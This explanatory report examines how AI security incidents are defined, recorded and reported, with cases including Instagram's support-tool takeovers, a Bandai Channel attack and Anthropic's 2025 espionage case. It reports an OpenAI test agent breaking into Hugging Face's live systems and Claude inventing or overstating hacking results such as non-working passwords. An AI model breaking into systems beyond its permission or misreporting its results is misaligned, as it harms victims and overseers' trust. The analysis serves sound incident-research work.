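# Reported AI security incidents and what they show about risk

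## What an AI security incident is and what people infer from one

An AI security incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI system or uses one to attack others, or in which an AI system gains access it should not have. Companies, police forces and journalists report such events every week, and several public databases collect the reports. Readers tend to draw broader conclusions from them, for instance that criminals have become more capable, that attacks are becoming more frequent, or that the danger is mostly hype. Judging whether a given report supports such a conclusion requires a few definitions from computer security and a few statistical ideas from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations.

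### Three kinds of event

The takeover of Instagram accounts in spring 2026 is an example of an attack on an AI system. Meta, which owns Instagram, ran an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of their accounts. Attackers asked the tool for a password-reset link and gave their own email address, and the link went to that address. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31.

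Accounts differ on what failed. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers had simply asked Meta's chatbot to link their address to the target's account. Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the tool had worked as intended and that a bug in separate code had left the address unchecked. If so, an ordinary web form with the same bug would presumably have failed in the same way. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, doubted that the case even counted as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system obeys them.

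On November 4, 2025, an attacker used a program made with AI to send false commands to the servers of Bandai Channel, a Japanese anime streaming service. The commands cancelled 46,812 accounts in under four hours. The following July, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old boy, who admitted to the attack. According to the news report *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*, he found the flaw himself by analysing the company's data traffic and made the program with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Security researchers call this misuse, meaning that a person uses a working AI system for a harmful purpose.

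An AI system can also break in without a human attacker choosing the target. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16 and published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. Such an agent is a program that carries out long chains of actions without a person directing each one. Hugging Face did not know which model powered the agent, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing internally for hacking skills. An AI system had therefore gained access on its own, in what had looked like a criminal's attack using AI. Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack or whether AI was involved, can change how an incident is classified days after the first headlines.

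*Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, uses "AI security incident" more narrowly, for attacks on AI systems only, and treats the offensive use of AI separately. The Bandai Channel case would not count as an AI security incident under that definition.

### Incidents, hazards, vulnerabilities and proofs of concept

Definitions of AI incidents often come from the AI Incident Database or the OECD. The database is a public collection run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries that runs its own AI incident monitor.

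The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Editors apply a but-for test to the AI's role, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the sole or main cause. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record public allegations and do not rule on whether each one is true.

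In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and financial loss counts as harm to property. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm.

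The two schemes treat near misses differently. If a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the victim's transfer at the last moment, Atherton and McGregor count this as near harm, and therefore as an incident, because someone outside the system prevented the loss. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. The two organisations could therefore report different numbers of incidents for the same year without either being wrong.

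A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could attack, whether or not anyone has done so. A proof of concept is a demonstration, usually by researchers, that an attack can work under stated conditions. In the Instagram case, the missing address check was a vulnerability, and in the OECD's terms a hazard, for as long as the flaw was in the live system. A researcher who used it to reset the password of her own test account would have produced a proof of concept. It became an incident when strangers took over other people's accounts.

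People who run incident databases have had to decide how to classify flaws that nobody has exploited. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) described a backlog of such submissions to one database, including an article on how small changes to a street sign could fool machine-learning systems. They did not count these submissions as incidents and created a second category, the "issue", for harms that have not yet occurred or been detected. Under the database's current guide, papers on theoretical attacks are still classified as issues. Proofs of concept are normally excluded from the incidents unless they lead to harm, or a credible near harm, outside the demonstration.

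Computer security defines incidents more loosely. Bieringer and colleagues adopt its definition, an occurrence that "actually or potentially" endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and they include findings from security tests. A laboratory break-in that the AI Incident Database would leave out can therefore be an incident to a security engineer. Anyone comparing two incident totals has to check which definition each one uses before interpreting the difference.

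### Risk, and the terms for measuring it

Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. For recurring attacks, this in practice means multiplying frequency by severity for a stated population and period. If 20 out of 1,000 companies suffer an AI-assisted break-in during a year, at an average loss of $50,000, the risk is $1,000 per company per year. The risk by this measure is the same if only one of the 1,000 companies suffers a break-in and loses $1 million, although the press would treat the two years very differently and that company might not survive.

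The population behind a risk figure has to be explicit because risk is seldom the same across a group. Meta wrote that an intruder with a reset link could log in to an Instagram account if its owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, a second check besides the password. A single figure for all Instagram users would average the people whose accounts were open to takeover with those the flaw hardly affected.

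Frequency is usually the harder half to establish. Suppose that AI support tools handle 10 million password requests in a year, that 50 of them end in a stolen account, and that 5 of those thefts reach a public database. The 10 million requests are the *exposure*, the number of opportunities for harm to occur. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, here 5 per million. The *reporting rate* is the share of harmful events that end up in the record, here one in ten. A raw count of incidents mixes all three, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. (Security engineers also use "exposure" for the possibility that an attack will exploit a vulnerability, which is a different idea.)

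*Selection bias* is distortion that arises when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones. SecurityWeek's article on the Instagram takeovers named the accounts of the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and a senior figure in the US Space Force. It didn't name the other twenty thousand or so, and a reader who knew only the named accounts would get a misleading picture of the typical victim. Mengesha and colleagues describe the same bias in databases that draw on news, which over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in the English-language press and under-represent slow or diffuse harm.

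The *base rate* is how common something is in the whole population, before considering the evidence in a particular case. Suppose that AI wrote 5% of all malicious programs, and that a test for AI authorship flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of those written by people. Out of 1,000 malicious programs, the test flags 45 of the 50 written by AI and 95 of the 950 written by people. Only 45 of the 140 flagged programs, about a third, were written by AI, even though the test is right 90% of the time.

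### Six claims that a report may support

People cite incident reports for six different claims, and each generally needs more evidence than the one before it.

1. **It happened.** The victim, a regulator or a court confirms the event and the harm.
2. **This actor did it.** Technical traces, records or a confession tie the attack to a particular person or group, which the security trade calls a threat actor.
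3. **AI did this much of it.** Logs or recovered material show which steps the AI system carried out.
4. **AI made a difference.** A comparison shows what the same attacker could have done without AI. The gain is called uplift.
5. **Such attacks are common.** A count of attacks exists for a known population, along with a measure of exposure.
6. **They are increasing.** Two such measurements exist, made in the same way at different times.

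The order is only a rough guide to the burden of proof. For example, Hugging Face's staff established that an AI agent had run the intrusion before they knew whose agent it was.

When AI did part of the work in an attack, it is easy to assume without noticing that it also gave the attacker uplift, meaning that he could do more than he could have done without it. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text, counts the case as an AI incident because the use of ChatGPT "directly contributed to the harm". Hiru News quoted the boy as saying that he had written the source code himself and, because the processing was slow, had turned to ChatGPT to complete it in a different programming language. Both statements can be true, since ChatGPT did part of the work and the boy already knew about the flaw and had a first version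 of the program. Nobody has shown how many accounts he could have cancelled with that version before the company noticed.

News of an AI security incident can include little evidence for its claims. In an invented example, a chain of 40 dental clinics announces that hackers used AI to steal 30,000 patient records. Its security contractor blames a known criminal gang and says that the fraudulent emails, and a script the hackers left on a server, "bear the hallmarks of AI". The contractor says it has handled nine such cases this year, up from three last year, and warns of a wave of attacks.

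We can be fairly confident that a theft happened, since the clinics have little to gain from inventing one. The figure of 30,000 is less certain, because the clinics may have counted every record the hackers could reach rather than only those they took. Meta similarly called its own count for Nebraska an upper bound, because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' owners.

The claim that the gang carried out the attack rests on the contractor's word. An analyst who wanted others to check the attribution would publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as an address or a file fingerprint, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. The item contains none, so outsiders cannot compare this attack with the gang's earlier ones.

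AI's share of the work is even less certain. "Hallmarks" could mean fluent emails and tidy comments in the code, but people also produce these, so any inference from them must fully account for the base rate. An AI company's usage logs, or instructions to a chatbot found on a seized computer, would be much better evidence. Even these might show only that AI polished the emails while a person worked out how to break in.

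The item contains no evidence about uplift. The uplift in this theft may be close to zero if the gang robbed clinics by the same method before it had AI. But if the gang now robs ten clinics in the time one used to take, the uplift is large, even though no single theft would look new.

Nine cases at one contractor also cannot show that such attacks are common. They could be nine out of a dozen investigations or nine out of 900, and the firm's clients may not resemble other businesses. The rise from three to nine may not reflect a trend, because the firm may have tripled its clientele or its analysts may have started looking for signs of AI only this year.

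### Two opposite errors

The best-known incidents are a poor guide to the rest, because cases often become public for being striking. Treating them as typical is a common error. A single confirmed case can still show that something is possible. The intrusion at Hugging Face proved that AI models can break into another company's live systems, but it is very weak evidence of how often they do so.

The opposite error is to treat sparse or missing data as proof that no harm occurred, which Mengesha and colleagues list among the basic problems with incident counts. Attackers exploited Instagram's support tool for six weeks before Meta discovered it, and during that time the company's own records would presumably have shown no incident of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues instead treat the total in a public database as a minimum for the true harm, though this holds only to the extent that the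 recorded allegations are true. They recommend giving no estimate when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest.

A clean record can be reassuring, depending on how many harms observers would notice. If 3,000 independent uses of a system lead to no reported harm, and observers would have noticed any, a standard statistical rule puts the harm rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If observers notice only a tenth of harms, the same record rules out only rates above about 1 in 100. If the reporting rate is unknown, the record sets no useful upper limit on the harm rate.

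## How an attack gets into the public record, and which ones do not

An event must pass several filters before anyone can count it, so the reporting rate is the product of the rates at which events pass each one. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish six filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person willing to report it, the report must enter a database, and the event must fit the database's definition.

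### How the filters multiply

Suppose an attacker uses an AI agent to break into a mid-sized manufacturer and copy its customer list. The company may never notice. If it does, its investigators may not realise that AI was involved, because server logs show which commands arrived but seldom show what wrote them. The investigators will probably write up their findings, but the company has little reason to publish them. Now suppose a shop's chatbot insults a customer, who posts the screenshots. For both events, the table gives an invented probability of passing each filter, given that the event has passed the filters above it.

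| Filter | Quiet intrusion | Viral chatbot failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attribution to AI | 0.2 | 1 |
| Recording | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Disclosure | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Capture by a database | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Fit with its scope | 1 | 0.95 |
| **All six multiplied** | **0.004 (0.4%)** | **0.69 (69%)** |

The database would contain four of every 1,000 such intrusions and about 690 of every 1,000 such chatbot failures. Even if quiet intrusions were a hundred times as common as chatbot failures, the database would still contain more chatbot failures. Disclosure, the strictest filter, lets through one intrusion in ten, so most of the gap arises because the filters' effects multiply. If investigators learned to recognise AI twice as often, the recorded intrusions would double from four to eight even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

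The Bandai Channel case shows that public knowledge of AI's role in an attack can depend on a single arrest. The company could hardly miss the cancelled accounts, but ChatGPT's part in the attack became public only when police arrested the boy eight months later. If they had not found him, the attack would presumably have been recorded as an ordinary hack.

The same multiplication explains why news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country few English-language journalists cover, a harm that is unlikely to be included. Attackers add another bias, since a thief who wants to keep his access has good reason to stay hidden.

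### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that volunteers had sent in 5,866 submissions by the first half of 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most submissions are news articles. Most contributors send in what they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts or search in other languages. Human editors group the reports on each event under one incident number.

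The OECD's monitor is almost fully automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. One language model discards clusters that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the majority decides the label. Before adding a new entry, the software compares its summary with the ten most similar existing ones, and a language model judges whether they belong together. (This describes the system as of 2025; the live version has more categories.)

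When Mengesha and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Both have grown since. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1828, though this is an identifier and may differ somewhat from the true total. On December 2, the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined.

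Much of the difference comes from what each counts. The monitor's page had nine entries dated December 2, and only one was an attack. The three incidents were a break-in at an internet provider and two copyright disputes. The other six entries were hazards, including Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction, the Greek prime minister's advice to students about deepfakes, and a British minister's suggestion, after a cyberattack on a government department, that people keep two bank accounts.

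Duplicates also inflate the monitor's total. The software adds articles to an entry for four days after the event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Courts and investigators take much longer than four days. One of the two copyright entries concerned a 2025 settlement in which the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. The settlement apparently appeared again because a new article discussed a Croatian novelist whose work was among those books.

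The third source of inflation is the composite story, in which a journalist describes a pattern by combining many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, and three individual cases remained after they removed composites and duplicates.

The AI Incident Database also contains composite entries, so a single entry can represent one victim or tens of thousands. Its 12 matching entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because two of them summarised behaviour across whole platforms.

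The date a database gives for an incident may be months away from when it happened. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the records of the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and another collection, AIAAIC. After removing duplicates and entries without actual harm, they had 9,001 incidents since 2016. Where they knew both when the harm began and the date a database gave, the median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of these incidents it was more than 485 days. The AI Incident Database dates the Instagram takeovers to May 31, 2026, the day Meta discovered them, although attackers had begun in April.

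Editors' own research can produce apparent waves of incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) summarizes the 148 incident numbers added from May to July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because reports of manipulated videos around an election there led Atherton to search back through the local press. The 148 also include a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. The same caution applies to the total. Atherton reported that it grew by only 108 numbers in the three months to January, and the acceleration since then may come partly from new harm and partly from harder work by editors.

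### What the MIT tracker adds

The AI Incident Tracker, run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Initiative, adds labels to the AI Incident Database but no new incidents. A language model reads each incident's reports and classifies the type of risk, the cause, the severity of ten kinds of harm and the risk level under EU law. A researcher can then find, for example, how many severe incidents since 2020 were intentional without reading hundreds of reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that about half of all incidents are labeled "intentional" and that malicious use is the largest category. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of that category, so a chart of "malicious actors" mostly shows deception and provides little information about computer break-ins.

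The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of the labels on ten incidents. Two human experts classified the incidents independently, then agreed on a common answer. Their independent severity ratings had an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four of the eight language models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the best model matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five classifications. However, they tested it on the same ten incidents they had used to improve the instructions.

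In a small pilot, language models applied these labels about as consistently as people do. But people are not very consistent when they label severity, so a small shift in the average severity of incidents could easily come from the labelling. Better labels also cannot correct for incidents that nobody submitted.

### Who gains from reporting

Victims often report attacks because the law requires them to. American laws on breaches of personal data, for example, required Meta's letters to state authorities about the Instagram takeovers. Without such a duty, a company weighs the benefit of warning others against the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and further attacks. Companies have even less reason to report attacks that fail. In breach statistics from Verizon, an American telecoms company, 87% of the incidents recorded at large financial companies in one year were confirmed breaches, and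 96% in the next. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that attackers succeed so often, and suggest that banks are dealing with failed attacks internally. Individual victims may not report an attack because they are ashamed or don't know that the voice on the telephone was cloned.

AI companies' usage logs are the best evidence of how attackers use their systems. Publishing a case can warn other companies and make the publisher look vigilant, but it also reveals that the safeguards failed, and a court may later read the admission. Companies usually choose which cases to describe, and some also publish figures on banned accounts. They have less choice when someone else has the evidence. By the time OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the victim had already published an account and gone to the police.

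Security vendors have a commercial reason to publicize striking attacks. The first firm to describe a new kind of AI attack can expect press coverage and perhaps customers, but is unlikely to sell protection against a threat it found to be ordinary. Vendors' clients generally want to stay anonymous, so outsiders often cannot check the story with the victim. In the monitor's summary of the December break-in, for example, Microsoft, which sells security software, named the attackers' AI tool, but the internet provider was not named. Vendors' reports can still be accurate, because vendors investigate more intrusions than almost anyone else and would risk their reputation with other experts by inventing cases.

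Governments publish cases when they prosecute someone or want the public to take precautions. They may hold back others to protect an investigation or national security. Mengesha and colleagues mention this as a reason databases miss terrorism-related incidents. Journalists prefer novelty, famous victims and documents they can quote. Attackers mostly say nothing, but extortionists may name their victims to force a payment, and criminals who sell AI tools have a reason to exaggerate what the tools can do.

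Vendors and journalists have reasons to overstate AI's part in attacks that become public, while victims have reasons to keep attacks secret. The public record can therefore exaggerate AI's role in individual cases and still leave out many attacks.

### When attention raises the count and routine lowers it

Public attention affects several filters at once. After a famous AI attack, investigators look for signs of AI, victims are less embarrassed to mention it, editors commission articles, and volunteers submit them to incident databases. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, noted that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. ChatGPT also made AI a daily news subject in those years.

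The OECD tries to adjust for media attention by dividing the number of incidents and hazards in its monitor by the number of all AI-related news events. According to the monitor's page, this share has fallen, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the monitor, described it as stable. Either result makes it less likely that the rising total reflects more danger per news event. But neither measures danger per use of AI, since the share also falls when newspapers print more articles about AI companies' stock prices.

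Journalists report a smaller share of attacks once that kind of attack is familiar. Suppose that criminals use AI in 100 break-ins in one year and journalists report 20 of them. The next year there are 1,000, but journalists report only 15 because the story is old. Reported attacks fall by a quarter while actual attacks increase tenfold. Something similar may have happened with robots. The AI Incident Database analyzed press coverage and found that articles about robot incidents declined significantly after 2018 while those about self-driving cars kept increasing, which it interpreted as a sign that journalists' focus had shifted. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also found that some themes received a growing share of coverage, while others received a declining or intermittent share.

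Once a harm becomes common enough, counting individual reports is no longer a sensible way to measure it. Mengesha and colleagues give sexual deepfakes as an example and recommend surveys and platform data instead. If AI assistance becomes normal in cybercrime, it will be no more newsworthy than attackers' use of the internet, and the databases may not record the change at all.

### What companies tell their investors

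Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Because misleading investors can bring legal liability, companies might disclose incidents in these filings that they would rather not publicise.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested this with their 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Language models sorted both the incidents and the risk warnings into 24 types, and their labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 each. For the 1,901 incidents where a company had filed both before and after the event, the researchers checked whether the filings mentioned the type of risk involved.

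| Did the company's filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Coverage depended heavily on the kind of harm. The filings included the risk type for 67% of system failures (errors, unreliable systems and security flaws) but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Coverage has also improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

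A company that warns of a type of risk discloses much less than one that reports an event. Meta's annual report of January 2026 mentioned prompt injection and errors by AI agents as things that might happen. It would have counted as disclosure of security vulnerabilities whether or not anyone had ever attacked Meta. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Their warnings seem to follow the public discussion of AI more than their own experience. At the end of 2022, one company in the sample warned of AI-related cyberattacks and weapons. By the third quarter of 2026, 45% did. Companies that began to warn of a new type of risk had suffered an incident of that type in the previous year in only 6% of cases.

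The sample also underrepresents attacks. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the sample, often because nobody could name a company that had provided or deployed the AI. Companies without SEC filings, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are missing. So although the findings are good evidence that investor documents cannot replace an incident register, they are weak evidence of how often companies conceal attacks.

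### What the law requires

Three laws require some AI companies to report incidents to the authorities. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | From when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office | August 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | No duty to publish |
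| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | National authorities, in some cases the AI Office | In practice December 2027 or August 2028 | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | State authorities | January 2027 | No duty to publish reports |

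Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to affect the whole EU market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce Article 55 on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

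Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the postponed sections, and Article 73 is not among them. But those sections define which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect until they apply. The amendment also requires some reports to go directly to the AI Office, notably where one company makes both the model and the system built on it, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)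 notes.

Lawyers disagree about what Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers. By early September, OpenAI had filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the intrusion at Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be. Other lawyers think a research exemption puts a company's internal tests outside the Act, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models, after finding that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

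The American laws are narrower. Both apply to a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and New York gives them 72 hours. As passed in 2025, California's law covers the theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, only if it causes death or injury, so a theft that hurts no one could go unreported.

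The Instagram takeovers and the attack on Bandai Channel probably would not have triggered a report under any of these laws, because a password-reset tool isn't clearly a high-risk system and cancelling subscriptions doesn't amount to a catastrophe.

### Mandatory, voluntary or mixed reporting

The case for mandatory reporting starts with the SEC study, in which companies reported 1.7% of incidents. If companies are usually better off staying silent, only a legal duty will make them report. Since 2021, American regulators have required makers and operators of self-driving cars to report crashes above a set threshold. Mengesha and colleagues could therefore take the number of crashes, 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, directly from an official source. No such source existed for AI-assisted breaches at large financial companies, so they had to declare that trend unclassifiable. Publication may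 also prevent harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

A duty to report can also produce uninformative reports. Before 2011, companies that warned investors about cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer a breach later. The SEC then issued guidance on such warnings, and companies began to include them regardless of their actual risk, which made the warnings a weaker predictor of breaches. Fixed legal definitions can become outdated, and a company that fears punishment may investigate less thoroughly to avoid finding anything it would have to report.

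Supporters of voluntary reporting point to aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and mechanics about mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. People describe errors that no inspector would have found, and do so before an accident. But operators must still report accidents to a separate investigating agency. Hospital reporting systems depend on staff coming forward, and in 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that they had captured only about 14% of the events in which Medicare patients were harmed.

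A mixed system like aviation's seems the best fit for AI security. Companies would have to report severe incidents, staff and researchers could report near misses in confidence, and an independent body would publish the combined figures without naming victims. That body would also need reports from outside the AI companies, because the victim of an attack often knows things the model's maker does not. The main objection is that attackers would learn from published details, which is a reason to delay publishing some of them until the flaws are fixed.

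Even a perfect reporting law would leave most quiet attacks unrecorded, because victims can't report attacks they haven't noticed. In the hypothetical intrusion at the manufacturer, full compliance would raise the chance of disclosure from 0.1 to 1, and the share of such intrusions in the database from 0.4% to 4%. A public register that captured every report would then raise that share to 8%. Recording the remaining 92% would depend on better detection, better evidence of AI's involvement and better record-keeping by victims.

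## Judging a single report, with the 2025 Claude Code espionage case

When an attack becomes public, readers often have only one account of it, written by a company that holds most of the evidence. This was true of the espionage campaign that Anthropic announced on November 13, 2025. The attackers had used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's AI model, Claude, write and run programs. Anthropic had found them through its own monitoring. Other security experts began disputing the account within a day.

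### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the work of a group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a "handful" of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating. It banned the accounts it found and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

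The human operators chose a target. Software they had built then gave tasks to several copies of Claude, which mapped the target's systems, searched for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Most of the hacking tools Claude used were ordinary open-source programs. The operators decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take.

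Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. The company also reported that Claude had frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

Some journalists and commentators got basic facts wrong. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is one of the most informative articles on the case, but its first sentence says the group breached at least 30 organisations, which was the number it targeted. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* said Anthropic had prevented the attack, although some of the intrusions succeeded. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, placed all the targets in the United States.

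### Did it happen?

The campaign almost certainly took place. Anthropic told the authorities and the affected organisations about it, and they could easily have exposed a false claim. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, also described the campaign to Congress under oath in December 2025. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

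The successful intrusions are harder to assess. Anthropic can see what attackers ask Claude to do and what Claude replies, but the company says some of those replies were false. Its investigators "validated" the successes, but the report doesn't explain how. A stolen database passing through Claude would be good evidence of a break-in, and much stronger than a message from Claude reporting a successful login.

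Anthropic withheld the victims' names, the exact number of intrusions and most details of what the attackers took. A public statement by one victim, or a letter to a regulator like those Meta sent about the Instagram takeovers, would settle whether at least one break-in occurred. But victims of espionage may stay quiet, and breach laws mainly cover personal data, so the lack of either is only weak evidence against the claim.

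### Who did it?

In a shorter announcement with the same title as the full report, Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Neither text contains evidence for this, but Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some to CyberScoop. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein added that he could not reveal everything.

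Office hours are weak evidence because they fit almost any salaried hacker in that part of the world, including one at a private company, and an attacker who wants to look Chinese can keep them on purpose. Shared infrastructure is harder to fake, but Anthropic did not publish the server addresses, so other security firms could not compare them with their own records.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for a Chinese state group to use a closely monitored American model when it could have built something private. She suggested that the group wanted Washington to notice. The group may also simply have found Claude better at the work than the alternatives.

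The attribution also suits Anthropic's political aims. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham urged the United States to restrict its adversaries' access to advanced AI chips, and he used the campaign as his main example of what China might do with AI. Readers therefore have reason to want an outside check, although Anthropic's political interest is not evidence that the attribution is wrong.

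Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) calls the campaign only "suspected" state-sponsored. The change may mean little, since the company uses the same word there for state-sponsored groups in general. Technical traces that a second firm could match to a known group would be the most useful evidence of whether a state sponsored the campaign. An indictment with evidence would also help.

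### How much did the AI do?

Anthropic based its figure of 80 to 90% on the speed, number and pattern of requests to Claude, but did not explain what it had counted. The figure is a share of "tactical" work in the full report, of the whole campaign in the announcement, and of the campaign's tasks in Graham's testimony.

The choice matters a lot. In a hypothetical campaign against 30 targets, the operators spend 255 hours building the software that runs the attacks, then 45 hours giving instructions and checking results. The AI works for 300 hours.

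| What is counted | AI | Humans | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and instructions sent | 20,000 | 200 | 99% |
| Hours during the attacks | 300 | 45 | 87% |
| Hours including preparation | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Critical decisions (five per target) | 0 | 150 | 0% |

All four percentages describe the same campaign. A headline writer could truthfully call it 99% automated even though humans made every important decision.

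Anthropic published enough detail to apply some of these measures to the real campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time was between about 86 and 99% in both. But humans made all the critical decisions, of which Anthropic counted perhaps four to six in each hacking campaign.

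Neither example includes the preparation. Klein told CyberScoop that building the software was the hardest part of the operation and that humans had done it. He also said that after Claude listed a target's systems, a human reviewed the list before Claude tested them.

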